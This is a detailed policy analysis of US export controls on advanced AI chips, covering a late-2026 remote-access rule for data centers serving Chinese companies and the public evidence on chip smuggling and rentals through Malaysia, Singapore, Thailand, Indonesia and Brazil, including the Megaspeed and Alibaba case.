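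The license requirement applies only if the party shipping or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the intended use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will be used that way, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores the facts. If a Taiwanese server maker reads in the press that its customer in Johor has built a hall for a Chinese AI company, it cannot safely ship the servers and rely on the lack of official notice as a defense.

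BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This goes further than the headquarters test. For example, a Singaporean start-up that is 30% owned by a Chinese investor may have no Chinese parent, but the data center should still find out about the investor. A seller that investigates properly but is deceived has a defense that it would not have under the five-country requirement.

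### How many chips are allowed

A license is necessary only if the data center supplies "significant" computing power, which BIS defines as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In chips, the limit works out as follows:

- **H100 or H200:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 = about 758 chips
- **B200:** 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 chips

At eight chips per server, a data center would exceed the limit with 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small buyers was more than twice that limit.

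A Chinese company could stay under the limit and still train a model that would have been near the frontier two years ago. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. The same training would take about five months on 758 of these chips. A company under the limit would struggle to compete with the leading companies, which now use much larger clusters.

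Because TPP measures speed, the limit depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not on how long it uses them. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year stays within it despite getting about 255 times as much computing.

The rule is less clear about whether a data center must add together the computing power it supplies to different Chinese customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same operator. Each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but their total of 15.8 million is over it. In the rule's background section, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the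 rest, which fits a combined limit better. The word "aggregate" could support either reading. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator would count all its Chinese customers toward one limit.

### Linked data centers

BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several of them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection can be enough to link them. If an operator gives a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Singapore, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the control applies.

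Large cloud companies may find this difficult because they normally connect their data centers so that work can move between them. If a company's whole Southeast Asian network counts as one linked facility, 12,000,000 TPP is a small allowance. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the limit and how BIS adds up sites.

A Chinese customer could still rent from several unrelated operators. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three operators whose data centers were not linked, it would have 2,100 chips while each operator stayed under the limit. Training one model across the three sites would be slow and awkward, but the customer could easily run a finished model on the chips or train several smaller ones.

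### When the customers change later

The remote-access control also applies to chips already in a data center. If the data center begins to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. This applies even if the servers do not move or change owners, because BIS treats serving large Chinese customers as a new use.

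Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 H200s in 2025, when it needed no license, and rents them all out to Malaysian companies. In 2027, a Chinese company rents 700 of them. Those chips total about 11.1 million TPP, so the operator needs no license. If the Chinese company then asks for 100 more, the total would rise to about 12.7 million, and the operator must get a license before agreeing. It would need one even if it had bought the servers secondhand and had never dealt with the original exporter.

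Cloud customers often add and release chips automatically, sometimes within minutes, so an operator with a Chinese customer near the limit would have to cap that customer's chip use in its software. Checking the contract once a year would not prevent a violation.

The EAR's *de minimis* rules normally exempt some foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS does not let companies use this exemption for foreign-made servers containing American chips if they know that the chips are for a restricted data center use.

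### The exemption for recommender systems

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. BIS wrote that these do not pose the same threat to national security as the uses it wants to prevent, such as developing weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A Chinese shopping company could therefore use several thousand H200s in Malaysia to recommend products without its data center needing a license under this control.

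Chips used for a permitted purpose one day can train a language model the next, so the operator has to know what its customer is doing. But many cloud companies avoid inspecting their customers' work because it contains trade secrets and personal data. An operator could write the permitted use into the contract and look for signs of other activity, but it would depend heavily on the customer's honesty.

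The boundary is also becoming harder to draw. Some companies now build recommender systems from large models similar to those behind chatbots, and the same model may both recommend products and answer customers' questions. If an operator claimed the exemption for a general-purpose model only because a shop uses it, the claim would be weak.

### How BIS judges applications

BIS reviews these applications case by case, whereas a Chinese company's subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia. Renting the chips is therefore easier than buying them, although BIS describes the remote-access control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

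This lets the administration choose how to use the control. In one scenario in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), President Trump makes a deal that directs Chinese demand to large American cloud companies. Computing power installed in the United States peaks in 2027 at seven times the amount available to Chinese companies, then falls to three or five times by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. In the other scenario, strict enforcement raises the 2027 ratio from six to twelve. That scenario also assumes less smuggling and an end to H200 sales to China, so Rhodium's figures do not isolate the effect of the remote-access control.

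BIS could approve American operators and refuse local ones, or refuse nearly everyone, without changing the rule's wording.

### The 90 days for existing providers

A data center that was already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19, 2026 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. An operator that took on its first large Chinese customer on November 20 does not get the extra time.

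The operator must have the license within 90 days, and it could miss that deadline even if it applies on the first day. BIS's regulations normally allow the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

BIS wrote that operators who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", but it did not say that continuing an existing service would itself break the law. This may reflect a weakness in its legal position. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, these operators were selling a service that needed no license, and an operator that keeps the same customer on the same servers has not obviously changed how those servers are used. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

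A data center may have little interest in testing that argument, since BIS could respond by putting it on the Entity List.

### Which license a data center in Malaysia needs

A single delivery can require a license under both the five-country requirement and the remote-access control. The table shows what a supplier needs in order to ship new H200 servers to a data center in Malaysia. "Large Chinese customers" means that the supplier knows the data center will provide them with more than 12,000,000 TPP for purposes other than recommender systems. If a data center changes its customers without buying new chips, the five-country requirement does not apply, but the remote-access control still can.

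| Operator of the data center | No Chinese customers | Large Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned | No license, if the reporting conditions are met | License under the remote-access control |
| Locally owned | License under the five-country requirement | License under both |

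## What is the evidence that chips were smuggled through these countries?

Smugglers have moved advanced AI chips to China through Southeast Asia, but nobody knows how many, and the evidence varies widely among the five countries. Malaysia comes up most often, usually as the place where servers arrived before going on to China or disappearing. Singapore comes up mainly because companies that bought the servers had their offices there. US prosecutors have described a route through Thailand. The evidence for Indonesia is indirect, and none of the cases described below involves Brazil.

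Most specific claims of smuggling come from indictments, journalists' sources and trade records. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove. Trade records can show that servers entered Malaysia, but not whether they are still there. Only a few people have admitted to smuggling in court.

### Criminal cases

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that went to Malaysia. The transactions were worth about $390 million. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that the government was investigating whether the servers, from Dell and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), contained Nvidia chips barred from China. Singapore's law minister said at the time that he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination.

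Singapore charged the men with fraud because it enforces its own laws, not US export controls. A conviction would show that they lied about the end user, but not that the servers reached China. The broadcaster CNA linked the case to inquiries into how the Chinese company DeepSeek got its chips, but Fortune (2025) noted that CNA did not disclose its source. DeepSeek says it used A100s and H800s acquired before the United States cut off access to them.

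US prosecutors have brought several cases since then. The table lists the Singapore case, three US cases with an alleged route through Southeast Asia, and one US case that led to a guilty plea.

| Case | Route | Goods | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore, February 2025 | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Servers worth about $390 million | Fraud charges |
| Two Chinese nationals in California, August 2025 | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, then China | H100s and other chips worth tens of millions of dollars | US charges |
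| Four people in Florida, Alabama and California, November 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand, then China | 400 A100s delivered; later shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | US charges |
| Alan Hao Hsu of Texas, December 2025 | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty plea |
| Three people linked to Supermicro, March 2026 | An unnamed Southeast Asian company, then China | Servers worth billions of dollars | US charges |

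Hsu's plea, which CyberScoop reported, is the strongest evidence in the table that people smuggled large numbers of chips to China. But it provides little evidence about whether chips passed through the five countries, because his case centered on false paperwork for shipments leaving the United States.

The case that most clearly describes a route through Malaysia and Thailand is much smaller. According to the indictment, the four defendants received about $3.9 million from China, enough to buy roughly one rack of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. The 400 A100s were an old model, first sold in 2020, that only just exceeds the limit in entry 3A090. The case supports the claim that the route existed, but not that it carried enough chips to matter to China's AI industry.

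The Supermicro case is much larger. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FBI accused Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Police arrested Liaw and Sun in March 2026, while Chang remained a fugitive.

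If prosecutors prove this, one Southeast Asian company will have diverted more than may have been diverted in all the other cases in the table combined. But the indictment does not name the company's country, so it cannot be counted as evidence against any particular one of the five countries.

Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. A clean inspection therefore may not show that the chips are still in the data center, because some of the servers an inspector counts could be dummies.

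The number of cases is still growing. In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments announced in a joint statement that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations (Department of Justice, 2026). The departments valued the chips in "billions of dollars" but did not break the figure down by country or say how many chips reached China.

### Malaysia's own inquiry

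After Singapore brought its charges, Malaysia said it would act against any local companies that had taken part. In July 2025, it began requiring a permit to send advanced American AI chips out of the country.

The inquiry has produced little public evidence about where the servers went, but that is only weak evidence that there was no wrongdoing. The trade minister complained of poor records, so Malaysian officials may know that a server arrived but not who has it now.

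### What Megaspeed bought

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers and rents out computing power. Nobody has been charged publicly, and the company denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed began as part of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It became a separate business in 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, according to Thairath Online. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, known in English as Alice Huang. She became a Megaspeed executive and had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US authorities suspect she is a Chinese spy, which China denies.

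In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* brought Megaspeed to public attention. It reported that in June 2024 the company was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year. A letter from Senator Cotton's office puts this at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales.

Later reports gave larger figures, but they measure different things:

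- **$4.6 billion** is the value of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed imported from 2023 to November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. It covers about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.
- **$7.5 billion** is the value of the imports that Alice Huang helped to arrange, according to the technology news site The Information, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*.
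- **$13.3 billion** is the total in contracts for Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed recorded in 2024 and 2025. Reuters found it in internal documents covering 110 contract approvals, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). (The headline gives the value in Singapore dollars.)

The customs figure is the best guide to how much hardware arrived, at least in Malaysia and Indonesia. It works out to about $33,800 per chip, which is a plausible price. The $13.3 billion measures how much business Megaspeed planned or agreed to rather than how much it received, because a contract may be amended, canceled or left unfilled.

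Some of the largest contracts were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another lists a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If the 440 systems were such racks, they would contain 31,680 chips.

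These contracts might be lawful. AsiaOne describes them as amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, and Chinese companies could legally rent chips outside China at the time. But they could not legally get around the 2023 controls by having someone else buy the chips for them. A deposit covering the cost of particular machines could therefore raise the question of who really bought them, but it isn't enough to settle it.

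### Did Megaspeed's chips reach China?

The public evidence does not establish that chips were smuggled through these countries. The Reuters documents do not show hardware reaching China or identify who ultimately used the computing power.

Investigators had several reasons to be suspicious. Cotton's letter, which summarizes the press investigation, describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. Employees said they rarely saw the executives, most of whom were based in China. Some of the chips came through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. At a Malaysian data center in Sedenak Tech Park, US officials found Megaspeed's Nvidia chips still in boxes.

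The boxes could fit either explanation. A company eager to earn rent would not normally leave expensive chips unused, so Megaspeed may have been holding them for someone else. But data centers often wait months for power or cooling, and the boxed chips were in Malaysia, not China.

Megaspeed also imported more hardware than it appeared to be using, according to Crypto News Navigator. The gap could be due to diversion, storage, delayed construction or incomplete data about its operations. A serial number count that traced each imported chip to a machine could help distinguish between these explanations, but no such count is public.

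The most specific claim of smuggling is The Information's report that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. Tom's Hardware describes a "labyrinth" of companies centered on a Chinese firm, Shanghai Century Litong, and connected to Megaspeed.

If The Information is right, the network must have obtained most of its H100s and H200s through companies or countries other than those in the customs data. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips into Malaysia and Indonesia, and more than half were Blackwells, which leaves fewer than 68,000 of all other kinds. If most of the 240,000 chips were H100s and H200s, there would be more than 120,000 of them. The claim is therefore about a larger network than Megaspeed, and it would be a mistake to add the 240,000 chips to the 136,000 or treat them as the same shipments.

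Megaspeed's suppliers could also have broken US law if its ultimate parent was in China, because they have needed a license for sales to such companies since November 2023, even for chips that never left Malaysia. Nvidia said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. But Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, also said the company had raised no "red flags" in Nvidia's checks, although it had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). When a new company with no revenue wants billions of dollars' worth of chips, suppliers ought to ask more questions about who is paying.

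### The investigations of Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

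In October 2025, Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating Megaspeed, for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", Newsio reported. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 but says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, which cites the Washington Post. If so, slow progress in Singapore is not entirely due to a lack of effort there.

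As of December 1, 2026, neither country had announced charges against Megaspeed. A two-year investigation is long, but not unusual when it involves several countries and billions of dollars in transactions.

House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia interfered in the US investigation of Megaspeed. In August 2025, Nvidia contacted Commerce Department investigators directly and asked to meet one of them. It told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had said it could do so, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). This account comes from an unnamed Commerce official. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to request answers and documents by December 1.

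BIS replied that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance, and that it looked forward to engaging with Congress. Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. The contact alone does not show interference, since a company asked for records may have good reasons to talk to investigators. The documents should show whether Nvidia asked for anything else.

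BIS placed Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List before the criminal investigation had finished, as Revell (*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026) and other journalists reported. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not say that any of them had diverted chips. A listing requires much less proof than a conviction, so it adds little to the evidence about past shipments.

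The seven include Apex. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous", denied diverting any restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal avenues (Liang 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

### Jensen Huang's testimony

On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, who had resigned and returned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous month, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. He told the chairman, Tim Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. In May 2025, he had told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion.

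Nvidia's chief executive has admitted that smuggling happens, and his admission carries some weight because Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls. But he gave no estimate of how many chips had gone to China, and he said Nvidia had neither knowingly diverted chips nor violated export controls.

Huang testified that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments, so Nvidia may have missed evidence of smuggling.

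Scott cited reports that Chinese-owned companies had received diverted American chips. He also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Politicians often discuss diversion and remote use together, but only diversion involves moving chips.

### Why billing figures for Singapore mislead

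Nvidia's revenue from Singapore grew from $2.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $23.7 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, according to Fortune. The later figure was about 18% of Nvidia's total revenue of $130.5 billion. Singapore has fewer than seven million people and little room for new data centers, so people have often cited this revenue as evidence of smuggling.

Nvidia's Singapore revenue mostly reflects where Nvidia bills its customers. If a multinational's Singapore office paid for servers that a factory in Taiwan shipped to Texas, for example, Nvidia would count the sale as Singapore revenue. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue. That would be less than $2.6 billion, about a ninth of the amount billed there.

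The smaller figure is also imperfect, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and its shipment data show only where it sent the chips. A chip that Nvidia delivered to Taiwan could later arrive in Singapore inside another company's server, and an investigator would also need the server maker's records to trace it.

Neither figure measures how many chips went to China. A smuggler could use a Singapore company to pay for servers that never enter Singapore, as the fraud case there illustrates, but an honest company with offices in several countries could do the same.

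### Estimates of total smuggling

In a June 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they drew on public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much had gone unreported.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, a range that allows for the higher prices smuggled chips often sell for, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. At that rate, roughly 67,000 to 133,000 chips would reach China in a year, well within the CNAS range. Because the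 two estimates used different methods, their agreement gives them some support, although both depend partly on press reporting.

Both figures are also old, since the CNAS estimate describes a period two years ago and the Financial Times figure covers a few months in early-to-mid 2025. Since then, Malaysia has introduced its export permits, US prosecutors have broken up several suspected networks, and BIS has opened a legal path for some H200 sales to China. Smugglers may now move fewer chips, or may have turned to newer ones that Chinese companies still cannot buy legally.

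Neither estimate includes the share of chips that went through the five countries. Chips could also have gone through Taiwan, Hong Kong or the Middle East, or directly from the United States, as in Hsu's case. So even a precise figure for all smuggling would not show how much of it a license requirement for these five countries could stop.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

For Thailand, the best evidence is the November 2025 case against four people accused of sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia. BIS also put a Thai Megaspeed company on the Entity List, and projects in the country appear in Megaspeed's internal records. This evidence makes Thailand's inclusion understandable, but it does not show whether the country was a major route or an occasional one.

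The evidence for Indonesia is weaker. The count of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips is based partly on Indonesian customs data, and Megaspeed recorded projects in the country. The Entity List also includes PT Megaspeed International. "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company, although Bot Mutiny reports that BIS listed the company under Malaysia. This evidence shows that Megaspeed did business in Indonesia or planned to, but not that any chips left Indonesia for China.

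There is even less public evidence that chips were smuggled through Brazil. Brazil does not appear as a route in the criminal cases described above, Megaspeed's reported projects were all in Southeast Asia, and none of the seven companies that BIS listed in November is Brazilian. BIS may have unpublished intelligence, but nothing in the public evidence described here supports the government's claim that Brazil presents a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

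## How do Chinese companies use data centers in these countries?

A Chinese company can use AI chips in Malaysia by renting computing power from a data center there. It sends its data and programs over the internet and receives the results the same way. Controls on smuggling don't prevent this, because the chips stay where the seller sent them.

### How a rental works

A typical rental has three steps:

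1. A company without a Chinese parent buys the servers.
2. It installs them in a building whose owner supplies space, electricity and cooling.
3. A Chinese company rents the computing power.

The buyer is often a "neocloud", a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips. Many neoclouds in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, sell computing power to Chinese clients, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

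A new neocloud can rarely afford to buy thousands of chips before it has customers, so it usually signs a large customer first and uses that customer's deposit or long-term contract to help pay for the chips. The customer may therefore decide which chips the neocloud buys, which makes the rental look more like a purchase.

Chinese companies also run their own data centers in the region. Alibaba's cloud business unveiled two in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). Alibaba can use ordinary servers in them, but renting advanced AI chips avoided the license requirement that applied to Chinese-owned buyers.

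### Was renting legal before November 19, 2026?

Companies widely treated these rentals as lawful, relying on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions.

The November 2026 rule nevertheless contains the assertions about earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The dispute matters because the US government generally has five years to bring a civil case, so a supplier could face a penalty in 2029 for a 2024 shipment.

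BIS could argue that a Chinese company renting chips from a neocloud was the real end user from the start, and that the supplier therefore needed a license under the 2023 rule. This argument is weak if the neocloud bought the chips at its own risk and rented them to various customers. It is stronger if the Chinese company chose the machines, paid for them in advance and was the only user. Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed raise the question of whether Alibaba was the real end user.

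### Speedmatrix, Alibaba and YTL

*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud companies and develops the Qwen AI models.

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company it set up in July 2023. Apex's ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, according to Liang, but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Apex therefore counts as a Chinese company under the chip controls.

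Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. On June 18, Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit for renting computing power. Customs records cited by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week, although the $4.6 billion import total given earlier covers a period starting in 2023.

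On the day of the payment, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. Lenders often take such security, but if Speedmatrix defaulted and the equipment included advanced AI chips, Apex would need a US license to lawfully take possession of them.

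In May 2026, the short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim needs independent support. The corporate records confirm the financial link but show a much smaller payment.

### Matching the contracts to the chips

According to Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters obtained, Speedmatrix placed large orders with Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership links to the Chinese company Inspur. The table uses the orders listed in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The chip counts assume eight chips per H100 or H200 server and 72 per GB300 unit, which is consistent with the prices.

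| Order from Aivres | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 units | $804 million | 17,900 |
| **Total** | **$2.4 billion** | **70,000** |

Two of these orders closely match agreements with Alibaba. One agreement, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 "computing modules", the same as the number of H200 servers in the third order.

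Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a rack of 72 GB300 chips performs about 180 petaflops at 16 bits. At 180 petaflops per rack, the added capacity equals exactly 249 racks, the number of GB300 units in the last order. Speedmatrix placed that order in July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Alibaba agreement called for delivery by February 28, 2026.

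The two matches make it very likely that Speedmatrix ordered these machines for Alibaba, though one alone could be a coincidence. Together the machines would contain about 36,000 chips. The 18,000 H200s alone would be about 24 times the limit in the new remote-access control.

The matches do not show that Alibaba used the chips, and Reuters could not establish which transactions were completed. The records also include monthly agreements for computing services from late 2024, worth about $14 million to $16 million each, which suggest that Megaspeed was already providing a service. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, $15 million would pay for roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100s for a month.

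Nanos, Nishball and Patel identify Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, a review for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud services for testing, which might be expected if the company built its data centers for one or two large customers.

### YTL's reply

On November 20, 2026, YTL Power International denied that its Johor data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. It called reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue" (Malaysiakini, *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, 2026) and "speculative and unsubstantiated" (The Star, *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy*, 2026). YTL said it provided colocation to customers including large US cloud companies and complied with Malaysian law and US controls.

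YTL denied helping to transfer chips, while the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba in YTL's building. Both could be accurate, because Alibaba could have used the chips without receiving them.

Megaspeed's records support YTL's description of its role. An entry from May 2025 lists a seven-year agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity, worth $897 million. That is about $111 per kilowatt per month, a plausible rent for space and power but far too little to include the chips. The full 96 megawatts could power racks holding about 50,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost more than $2 billion.

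YTL also said that the November 2026 rule did not affect its colocation business because the rule focuses on chip importers and companies that sell computing services to Chinese customers. Those are largely the companies that need a license, but a colocation provider can still lose a tenant that cannot get one.

### The November 2026 blacklisting

On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny reports that a committee makes these decisions, with officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

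| Company | Listed under | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that ordered the servers |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary |
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | Main company |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
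| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

BIS seems to have listed one company, PT Megaspeed International, under the wrong country. According to Tan, Malaysia's trade ministry said the company was not Malaysian and did not operate a data center or rent space in one in Malaysia.

The listing requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, not only for AI chips. BIS did not list YTL or Alibaba's parent company. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that this may be the first time the US has listed an Alibaba subsidiary, and that it is unclear what findings led to Apex's inclusion.

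BIS cited the risk of diversion, not remote rental, as its reason for the listing. In its denial, Alibaba responded to an accusation of smuggling but did not address whether Apex was the real buyer of chips that stayed in Malaysia.

### ByteDance, INF Tech and TikTok

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. The plan was about the same size as the two Alibaba agreements combined, and more than 100 times the limit that BIS later set.

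INF Tech, a much smaller AI company based in Shanghai, used the same kind of arrangement in Indonesia. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Blackwell servers from Aivres for about $100 million and that INF Tech would use them at a data center in Jakarta. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 2,300 chips, or seven times the new limit.

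Announcements about TikTok's own projects give the amounts of money involved but not the number of AI chips the company would use. In January 2025, Thailand's Board of Investment approved a TikTok data hosting project worth about $3.8 billion. In December 2025, TikTok announced a data center at the port of Pecém in Ceará, northeastern Brazil, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion). It is due to open in 2027. The Brazilian company Omnia will develop it, and Casa dos Ventos will supply wind power.

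A TikTok data center might contain few advanced AI chips, because a video company needs many ordinary servers to store and deliver videos. TikTok might also use the chips mainly to recommend videos, which the remote-access control allows. The Ceará project would still need licenses for advanced AI chips under the five-country requirement, and if TikTok bought the chips itself, the older controls on Chinese-owned buyers would apply too.

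A large Chinese-owned company plans to use the Ceará project's data center in Brazil, but this is not evidence that anyone has diverted chips there.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

The table brings together the deals for which it is possible to count or estimate the chips.

| Country | Arrangement | Approximate number of chips | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
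| Malaysia | Alibaba through Speedmatrix | 36,000 | Orders matching customer agreements; delivery unconfirmed |
| Malaysia | ByteDance through Aolani Cloud | 36,000 | A plan reported in March 2026 |
| Indonesia | INF Tech through Indosat | 2,300 | A purchase for a named customer |
| Indonesia | Alibaba through Megaspeed | 5,000 | A recorded project; chip count inferred from the price |
| Thailand | Megaspeed, customer unknown | 6,100 | Components bought for 85 racks in Bangkok |

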